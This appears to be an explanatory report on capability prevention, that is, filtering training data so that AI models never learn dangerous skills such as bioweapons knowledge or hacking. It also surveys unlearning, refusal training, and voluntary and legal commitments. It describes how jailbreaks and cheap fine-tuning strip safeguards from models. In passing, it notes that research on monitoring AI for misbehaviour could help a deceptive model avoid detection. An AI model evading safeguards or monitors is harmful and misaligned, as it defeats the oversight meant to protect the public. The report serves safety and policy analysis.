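# Commitments to build AI models that never learn dangerous capabilities

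## What it means for a model never to learn a dangerous skill

Capability prevention is an approach to AI safety in which a developer selects the training data, or changes the training method, so that a model never learns a particular dangerous skill. Developers usually instead train a model on nearly all available data and then teach it to decline certain requests. A training-stage commitment is a developer's promise to prevent a named capability, or a public body's requirement that it do so.

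Much of the research concerns biological weapons, which are grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. In 2025, developers began to treat this risk as near. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons. OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite both as the reason for their experiments with prevention, which they ran at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford.

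### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from across the internet. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Developers call the result a base model.

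Nobody writes a list of skills for the base model to acquire. Knowing some virology helps a model predict the next word of a virology paper, so it learns some, along with whatever else the text contains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

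After pretraining, many developers add a shorter stage, called mid-training or annealing, in which they raise the share of high-quality and specialist text. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, pretrained on 500 billion tokens and then annealed on 50 billion. Dangerous subjects are likely to appear in specialist text, so a developer who filters only the pretraining data could still teach the model about them at this stage.

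Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hold that these later stages mostly bring out capabilities the model gained in pretraining. That may be less true now, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use. A commitment that applies only to pretraining therefore leaves out part of how current models become capable.

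Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker who has the model's weights can use the same process to remove those refusals or to teach the model a subject it doesn't know.

### Three ways to handle one question

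In 2024 researchers published WMDP-Bio, a test of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. One question is about why it is difficult to build a laboratory genetic system for a large virus, and how one might get around the difficulty. Suppose a user asks three versions of the same model this question.

The developer gave one version refusal training, which means fine-tuning it on examples of declined requests. This version replies that it cannot help, but its weights still contain the knowledge of virology, and the training has changed only when the model will produce it.

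Another version has gone through unlearning. Its developer trained it on everything, including virology, and then trained it further to damage its knowledge of virology. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on virology texts towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on other texts steady. When asked the question, this version tends to give a wrong or garbled answer.

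For the last version, the developer removed the virology before training began. This is capability prevention, and the model has no answer to withhold. On a question with four options, it can only guess, and will be right about a quarter of the time. Rathi and Radford, who filtered medicine out of their training data, got one free-text answer that called bone cysts a type of bacteria and another that fluently named cancer as a possible cause of dry lips. Such a model does not reliably indicate that it lacks the knowledge, so a developer may still want it to refuse. When Rathi and Radford replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder during pretraining, the model learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered one. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

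Unlearning and prevention both require someone to decide which subjects the model should be bad at, called the forget domain, and which it should stay good at, called the retain domain. Rathi and Radford use medicine as the forget domain in their experiments. Biology is the part of the retain domain closest to medicine and most exposed to damage. They chose medicine as a proxy capability, a harmless body of knowledge measured in place of a dangerous one, because their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to give a readable signal on real weapons knowledge.

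### Why refusals and unlearning fell short

Users can get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. This is called jailbreaking, and it involves wording a request so that the model fails to treat it as forbidden. Developers have made jailbreaking harder, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put sophisticated attackers' success rate at about 50% when they had ten attempts.

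Someone who has a model's weights can undo its safety training with a small number of harmful training examples, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. The attacker can prompt the model to write these examples instead of collecting them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, said that when her team tampered with several recent models to remove their safeguards, doing so was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost".

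Unlearning was supposed to fix this by targeting the knowledge itself, but early results were discouraging. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and leaves them underneath, where a little more fine-tuning can revive them. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, and others broke a series of unlearning methods. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed that work and concluded that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer.

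Later work has also found weaknesses in unlearning. Tse and colleagues describe it as obscuring hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and cite leading methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Rathi and Radford compared the unlearning method RMU with filtering by counting how much medical text each model needed before it matched an unfiltered one. At their largest size, a model trained with single tokens removed needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, while a model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues, who also removed whole documents but worked with larger models and a narrower subject, report that filtering had an advantage of more than tenfold over the post-training safeguards they tested. Filtering performed better in both studies, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on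 the filter and the subject.

### Open and closed weights

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. A developer can keep them on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface, as Anthropic does with Claude. Or it can publish them, as DeepSeek did with R1, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but this is usually inaccurate because most of their developers do not release the training data or code.

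With a closed model, refusal training is one safeguard among several. The company can also screen requests and answers with separate classifiers, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and fix a weakness for every user at once. Publishing the weights removes all of these controls and can't be undone, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines. Tse and colleagues point out that one competent team can strip the safeguards and repost the model for people who lack the skill to do so themselves. They therefore argue that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could extract from it, and should set a lower threshold for calling it dangerous than they would for an equally capable closed model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), leading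 open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so dangerous skills that appear in closed models soon appear in open-weight ones.

The case for prevention is weaker for closed models, but it still exists because jailbreaks work on them too. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its refusals. Thieves could also steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Closed models also allow an approach that open ones do not. An EleutherAI post on the *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggests that a company could keep its model ignorant of a dual-use subject, one with both legitimate and harmful uses, and connect it to a database on that subject only for trusted users.

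### Four claims that people run together

A developer who says that its model never learned to help with biological weapons may be making any of four claims:

- The developer filtered the training data.
- The model does not show the capability.
- The model does not contain the capability.
- Nobody could cheaply give the model the capability.

People often offer evidence for one of these as if it established another. The sections that follow test each of them.

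A good record of the training could in principle prove that a developer filtered its data, but such records have been scarce. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for safety, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. Even a developer that filters honestly and carefully can miss text that teaches the skill. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from stray phrases in them.

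Whether a model shows a capability in testing depends on how hard the testers try to elicit it. A model that refuses every question will seem to lack the capability, as will one whose knowledge an unlearning method has scrambled. The unlearned model may even seem more ignorant than a model trained on filtered data. Before any tampering, Rathi and Radford's unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than their filtered models, but it recovered almost immediately once they began fine-tuning it. A buyer who compared the models' scores only at release would have wrongly concluded that the unlearned model knew less.

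Nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's weights whether it lacks a capability, so researchers tamper with the model and test whether the capability appears. EleutherAI's team fine-tuned its models on Wikitext, a collection of encyclopedia text with no particular connection to biological weapons. The models with post-training safeguards then regained their higher scores on WMDP-Bio, which is hard to explain unless the knowledge had been there all along. The filtered models did not improve, which is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge, though only from that one attack. But a model without the knowledge can still use it when somebody supplies it. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about a relevant paper, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the paper's abstract.

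The last claim concerns how much data, computing and money somebody would need to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one. A downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, as Tse and colleagues write, but can teach it from scratch, sometimes with little data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text for a model of about one billion parameters. After fine-tuning on roughly 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles. Pretraining had used some 20 billion tokens. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored below their unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio after training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

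The studies used different measures, which probably explains part of that gap. A model gets better at predicting medical prose as soon as it learns the vocabulary and form, but it needs particular facts to answer exam questions. The studies also differ in model size, subject and filter, so neither figure can be applied to a commercial model. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider even 300 million tokens a large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms. They expect good data to be harder for an attacker to get, and note that even the harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They therefore hope filtering will work against people who are short of data, but do not expect it to hold against someone with an unlimited supply.

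## What companies and governments have promised so far

Developers have rarely promised publicly that a model will lack a particular capability. Most of their promises are about training data, and the most explicit of these concern image models and child sexual abuse.

### Child sexual abuse material

On 23 April 2024, ten companies adopted the "Safety by Design" principles. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, wrote the principles with All Tech Is Human and some of the companies. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). Invoke, which offers an image-generation service, joined in July.

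In the text that Thorn (2024) published, each company makes these commitments about its training data:

- It will avoid or mitigate data with a known risk of containing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or related exploitation material.
- It will detect and remove such material, and report confirmed CSAM to the authorities.
- In data for image, video and audio models, it will address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content.

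The last of these comes closest to capability prevention. A generative model can combine things it learned separately, so one trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. A developer who keeps the two apart is trying to prevent that ability, which deleting illegal files alone does not do. But the companies promised only to "address" this risk, and the principles include no measure of success.

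The promises about data matter more here because the law limits testing. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual report on the principles, cites Meta's explanation that US federal law forbids creating such images even to test a safety system. A company therefore can't ask its model for them and count how often it produces them. The signatories promised to stress-test their models, but only within the bounds of the law.

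The commitment is voluntary, and Meta (2024) wrote in its announcement that the principles were "to be applied as appropriate".

### What the signatories reported

The companies agreed to publish their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended reports every three months, but some companies would only agree to annual ones, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025). Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic reported quarterly. Civitai hosts other people's models and Invoke does not develop its own, so neither had training data to clean.

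Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, took all its training data from the studios, had people review every item, and used software to separate sexual content from depictions of children. The company said the software was about 95% accurate at detecting sexual content and that its tools for estimating age performed worse. It reported checking all its datasets and finding no child sexual abuse material. This process is thorough, but a developer that collects billions of images from the web could not have people review each one. Thorn (2025) recorded that Metaphysic had no further progress to report in October 2024 or January 2025. Thorn has since moved to annual reports for companies that choose to take part.

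The larger developers' first reports, which cover the year to April 2025, differ a lot in detail. Google told Thorn that it filters at several stages, using classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. In 2025 it found some abuse material in data it was preparing for training, and reported it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Amazon has also found such material, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material in AI Training*, which cites Bloomberg's reporting. These discoveries show that the filters catch some abuse material, but they don't show how much the filters miss.

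Meta filters its research datasets for CSAM unless people have reviewed them in full or Meta has evidence that the platform they come from already screens for it. In the second case, Meta's promise depends on the other company's filter. When judging a platform, Meta considers its terms of service and public statements about moderation.

Anthropic was still adopting its measures a year after signing. It reported that it was setting up hash-matching and had begun applying a general filter for sexual content to images collected from the web. It also said it had trained no models that output images, video or audio during the period, which made the gap less serious.

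Mistral uses classifiers to remove all nudity from its image data, but declined to publish how well they perform. It also excludes websites with a record of illegal or problematic content. Mistral reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets, but Portnoff and Simpson add in a footnote that this figure refers to its filter for sexual content in general. Such a filter can miss exploitative images of children that contain no nudity. Mistral relied on Black Forest Labs, which was not among the eleven signatories, to generate images. Black Forest Labs (2026) has since written that it works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that fights online abuse, to filter known CSAM from its training data.

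Stability AI checked a subset of its training data against lists of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and found no matches. OpenAI gave the shortest answer and said only that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content from training data.

Thorn did not audit any of this. Portnoff and Simpson compared some companies' answers with their commitments, but only where the company agreed, and they relied on the company's own account. Thorn hopes that technical standards will eventually allow outside audits. It has led work on one such standard at the engineering body IEEE, where a working group voted in September 2025 to put a draft to ballot.

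The year's reports also suggest that companies have done least about the risk that a model will combine sexual content with depictions of children. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), which summarizes the first year, warns that removing CSAM from training data is not enough and that more companies need a way to deal with this risk. Only Metaphysic's survey answer on training data describes separating the two kinds of content, although Mistral's removal of all nudity should have a similar effect.

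### Nude images

In September 2024, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI made a broader promise to remove nude images from their training datasets. This was among the voluntary commitments the Biden administration announced against image-based sexual abuse, a term that covers both CSAM and intimate images of adults published without their consent. Most nude images are lawful, so the purpose is to limit what a model can learn to generate.

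According to the White House (2024), the companies promised to remove nude images "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Some exceptions make sense, since a model for examining skin diseases needs pictures of bare skin. But this wording lets each company decide what is appropriate, so an outsider would struggle to show that one had broken its promise.

The same five companies promised to stress-test their models. They and Common Crawl, a non-profit that supplies web data to AI developers, also promised to source their datasets responsibly and safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse. Common Crawl did not join the promise on nude images, although if it had removed them, no developer using its data would have had to.

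The White House gave no way to check these commitments and set no date for a progress report. Engadget's *White House gets voluntary commitments from AI companies to curb deepfake porn* pointed out that companies would face no consequences for failing to follow through, and that Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta had not joined. Amazon, Google and Meta had signed the Thorn principles five months earlier, but those principles do not require companies to remove lawful nude images.

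### Language models

For language models, the nearest equivalent is to remove text about weapons from the training data. Developers have mostly disclosed such filtering after training a model rather than promising it in advance. In the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not report in the card how much text it removed or what the models failed to learn as a result, and it did not commit to filtering the data for later models.

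In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after removing harmful CBRN content from the data. This was a research result, not a commitment about how Anthropic trains Claude.

Google, Meta and Mistral's answers to Thorn cover language models. Google gave its open-weight Gemma models as an example, Meta included the Llama series up to Llama 4, and Mistral described its filtering as a continuous process for all its models. But these answers are about sexual content, so they aren't evidence that any of the models lacks knowledge of biological weapons.

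Reflection pretrained *Beam*, a more recent open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of the company's safety work, but the filtering it describes is narrower than that phrase suggests. Reflection removed personal data, duplicate text (to reduce memorisation) and "not safe for work" content, which is chiefly sexual. The company says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

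Reflection also tested what Beam knows about biology. One test has 100 questions on laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Beam answered 61% correctly, the highest score among 13 open-weight models. According to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own areas. The top five models scored within one percentage point of each other, and Beam came eighth on two broader biology tests, so its first place means little. But its score shows that the filtering did not keep this knowledge out, and Reflection does not claim that it did.

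Reflection instead justifies releasing Beam by rating its biological risk as "Limited", because it judges that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This is partly reasonable, since withholding one model achieves little if an attacker can download another that is just as capable. But if every developer reasoned this way, they could justify each new model by pointing to earlier ones, however much weapons knowledge the models all contained.

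The company also relies on refusal training. In its own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Outside firms tested the finished model for weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. These tests don't show what Beam would do after someone removed its refusals through fine-tuning.

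### Policies that wait for the capability

Large developers have made more detailed promises in their frontier safety policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

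These policies mostly take an if-then form. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model comes close to having it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

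A developer with such a policy accepts that its model may learn the dangerous skill, and plans for what happens next. METR identified nine elements that recur across the policies, including protection against theft of the weights, limits on deployment and conditions for halting development, but training data is not among them. A developer could still filter its data to keep a model below a threshold. In a framework that METR (2025) hosts, one developer lists training data filtering among its safety mitigations, but it introduces the list with "such as", so it has not clearly committed to filtering any particular subject.

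Some thresholds also treat a refusal as a lack of the capability. Microsoft's policy rates a model "Low" for CBRN if it "does not respond to queries" about such attacks, or responds only with public information, so a model with good refusal training might qualify. Microsoft does promise to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it, which should catch some of these cases.

Companies can also rewrite their policies. METR counted Anthropic among eight companies with conditions for halting development, based on version 2.2 of its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with 3.0 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

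Capability prevention has an advantage when a developer changes its policy, because existing models still lack the subjects they never learned. But the developer can include those subjects in its next model's training data unless it has also promised to filter future data.

METR has also drafted a template for smaller developers, which does mention training data. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a company considers its models safe to develop and deploy, at least with respect to catastrophic risks, if all of these conditions hold:

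- The models score below a set level on tests of general ability.
- They score well below human experts and leading models on inexpensive tests of dangerous capabilities.
- The company has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

If any condition is not met, the company must adopt stricter measures, including more intensive testing and safeguards that match the results. The company may therefore give a model special training on biological data, but doing so triggers closer scrutiny.

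A company can check the condition on training data against its own records, without judging whether it has tested a model hard enough. But METR's condition covers only training on more biological data than a typical language model receives, so a model trained on all the virology on the public web could still meet it. The condition is more likely to affect developers of specialised biological models, such as Evo 2 and ESM3-open, which learn from genes or proteins. METR's template also provides for a yearly compliance audit by an outside organisation, which neither the Thorn principles nor the 2024 White House commitments require. However, the template is only an example, with blanks for the scores and the auditor, and has no force until a company adopts it.

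### Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a suitable mitigation for models that pose systemic risks. Other examples include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse harmful requests, and releasing it in stages. Signatories must adopt appropriate mitigations, but they do not have to filter their data if they can justify a different combination.

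The code also uses the if-then approach. In a passage that METR quotes, signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This requires a developer to know which tier its model has reached, but not to keep the model from reaching a higher one by limiting what it learns.

The code is more specific about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Thorn, which contributed to the drafting, companies have to document how they remove CSAM from training data and treat it as a systemic risk. This documentation could give outsiders more information, but the requirement doesn't set a standard for how well the removal process must work. The code still has stronger legal backing than the American pledges, because the EU can enforce the underlying Act.

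California's Senate Bill 53 makes part of the companies' voluntary practice mandatory. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. That provision covers capabilities a model already has and leaves the choice of training data to the developer.

The most recent American commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those terms concern how a company supervises itself and do not restrict what a model may learn. An external auditor could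 in principle examine a company's data filters, but the company would first have to make a commitment about filtering for the auditor to check.

### Promises of effort and promises of result

A developer can promise an effort, such as filtering its data, or a result, such as a dataset with no nude images or a model that scores below a certain level. The table separates these two kinds of promise and includes disclosures about gpt-oss and Beam for comparison.

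| Commitment or disclosure | Effort | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety by Design principles, 2024 | Avoid risky data, detect and remove CSAM, address the mixing of children and adult sexual content | No stated limit on what the finished model can produce | Companies' own reports, which Thorn does not audit |
| White House commitments, 2024 | Source data responsibly and stress-test models | No nude images in training data, "when appropriate" | None named |
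| gpt-oss disclosure, 2025 | OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text | No promise that the knowledge is absent | OpenAI's own account of the filter |
| Beam disclosure, 2026 | Reflection filtered sexual content and personal data, and plans filters for particular harms | No promise that dangerous knowledge is absent | Company and outside tests of the finished model |
| Frontier safety policies | Test for dangerous capabilities | Adequate safeguards once a model reaches a threshold | Internal and external oversight, which varies by company |
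| METR's template for smaller developers | No special training on chemical or biological data | Test scores below set levels, or else stricter measures | Yearly outside audit, if a company adopts the template |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Choose suitable mitigations, of which data filtering is one example | Acceptable risk, with no general requirement that a capability be absent | Documentation, backed by the EU's powers under the AI Act |
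| White House accord, 2026 | Set up internal controls and a board committee | No reported term on what a model may learn | External auditor |

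## Choosing which capabilities to leave out

Before a developer can filter anything, it has to name a capability and decide where it ends. "Biological weapons" is too vague to guide a filter, since somebody still has to rule on a textbook chapter about how viruses enter cells. Whether exclusion can work depends mostly on three questions:

- Does the capability rest on rare, specific knowledge or on general skill? A developer can remove facts that appear in a small set of documents, but not a skill that a model picks up from most of what it reads.
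- Can the developer separate the source material from useful material? If the same papers teach a reader to make a weapon and a vaccine, removing them costs the model both.
- How many legitimate users need the capability? A developer could give a few thousand specialists a separate model, but not every programmer.

### Hacking

Hacking is a poor candidate for exclusion on all three counts. A model learns to find security flaws from the same code it learns to program from, and defenders need the skill as much as attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited its release because of what it could do, and people began to dispute how far hacking skill is a by-product of learning to program.

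*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's own tests, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts.

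Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

AISI's evaluation measures hacking skill but not where it comes from. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later AISI post, provides some indirect evidence about its origin. It estimates that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and calculates from METR's results that the doubling time for software tasks in general was 4.2 months. We would expect similar rates if hacking skill grew out of programming skill, but also if developers had trained models hard on both.

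The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disputes Anthropic's account. Its author suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, which suit that method because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. The post also cites Mythos Preview's gains, which were very large in hacking, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. The author admits to speculating without inside information, so Anthropic's first-hand statement deserves more weight. But the word "explicitly" in that statement means Anthropic could still have trained the model on related tasks, such as finding and fixing bugs.

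If Anthropic is right, a developer could keep a model from learning to hack only by making it a worse programmer. A developer could instead promise not to use attacks as training tasks if the blog post is right, which would restrict post-training but not the pretraining data. That promise might not achieve much for long, as the post predicts that others will build similar training tasks and bring existing open-weight models to the same level within about a year.

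Anthropic has tried something in between. While training Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, rates the model's hacking skill as similar to that of Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.7 was more capable overall. This is the result one would hope for, but nobody outside the company can tell how much the efforts contributed without a normally trained version of Opus 4.7 for comparison. For a later model, Fable 5, Anthropic left the hacking skill in the underlying model and relied on classifiers that detect hacking requests and pass them to the older Opus 4.8.

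### Persuasion and deception

Persuasion is even harder to separate. A model can learn it from advertisements, speeches, court judgments, job applications and much fiction, and most people who ask a model for help with writing want the result to be at least somewhat persuasive. Deception is also hard to separate. To follow a detective story or recognise a fraudulent email, a model has to work out that one person wants another to believe something false. A developer who removed every text from which a model could learn to do this would have little left to train on.

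A developer may be able to use a narrower filter that removes research on how companies monitor their AI systems for misbehaviour. Few users need this research, and it would help a deceptive model avoid being caught. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, doubts that filtering works well for biology but has said he wouldn't rule it out for papers of this kind.

People who worry about deception usually worry about a tendency as well as a capability. A capability is what a model can do when somebody tries to bring it out, while a tendency is what it does without such effort. A model may be able to write a convincing lie for a novelist and still answer its users honestly. Changing the training data can also affect tendencies, but removing examples of the bad behaviour is not always the best way to change them.

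### What happens when developers remove toxic text

The best evidence on choosing which capabilities to leave out concerns toxic text, such as insults and slurs. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), an early study, found that filtering such text out of training data made models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens after post-training. They trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying numbers of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes.

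Before any treatment, the model trained with 10% toxic data scored 49.5 on a 100-point toxicity scale, worse than the clean model's 41.4. Weak steering lowered its score to 16.3, but lowered the clean model's only to 36.3. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, also worked better on the model trained with toxic data, lowering its score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Above 10%, the benefit of adding toxic data began to shrink.

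Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as they added examples of it. If a language model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity probably overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity disturbs them too.

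The advantage is less clear after accounting for the side effects of steering. Stronger steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and at the same strength it did more damage to the model trained with toxic data. At settings that did about equal damage, that model still scored much better on one set of prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on another (14.3 against 13.3). The models were also small. The experiment gives developers a reason to test toxicity filters before adopting them, but it doesn't establish that they should add abusive text to their training data.

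Another approach, safety pretraining, changes harmful text as well as removing it. It filters web pages with a safety classifier, rewrites some unsafe ones in a safer context, adds examples of refusals and the moral reasons for them, and tags harmful passages so that developers can steer the model away from such text later. The paper reports that the share of successful attacks on standard safety tests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks. This drop is the combined effect of all these steps, so it doesn't show what filtering alone would do. Much of the method also teaches the model how to respond to harmful material rather than keeping it ignorant.

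These results are therefore weak evidence against filtering weapons knowledge. A model needs to know what an insult looks like to avoid writing one, but it can recognise and decline a request for help making a weapon without knowing how to make it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model is some evidence for this, because it learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one. A developer would still be wise to keep news reports, history and arms-control documents in the data, because a model that had never read about biological weapons might not recognise that a request was dangerous.

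### Nuclear weapons and secret facts

Nuclear weapons are a better candidate for exclusion, because building one takes specific knowledge, much of it classified, that hardly anyone outside government legitimately needs. Separating that knowledge from useful material is harder, because weapons and reactors rely on the same physics. A developer also may not be allowed to know which facts it should remove.

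Anthropic worked around this with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept its classification low enough to share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Because Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations, it generated hundreds of artificial prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA to check.

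In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Judging by those percentages, only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, so the absence of false alarms is based on a small sample. When Anthropic began running the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. Anthropic needed a second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, to identify them as discussion of the news.

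This classifier screens conversations, and the partners have not said that they use it on training data. Officials who know the secrets could help build a training-data filter in the same way, by writing the indicators and checking the filter's decisions on artificial documents. But this filter would need to be more accurate than the classifier. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, it would remove a million from a collection of a billion, and many of these would probably be physics papers and reactor manuals that engineers need. The model would also learn from each dangerous document that the filter missed, whereas a missed conversation affects only one user. And because the list of indicators is not public, outsiders would have to trust the agency's judgment about what counts as dangerous.

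### Grading data about pathogens

In biology, much of the relevant knowledge is specific but already published, and it has many good uses. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (September 2026) quotes Dawn Bloxwich, who leads a Google DeepMind team that investigates suspicious activity, as saying that the information people use to create a bioweapon also helps them create an antidote or a vaccine.

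One response is to divide the data more finely. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI system could learn from each kind of data. These are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar names.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Proposed access | Examples of controls |
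|---|---|---|---|
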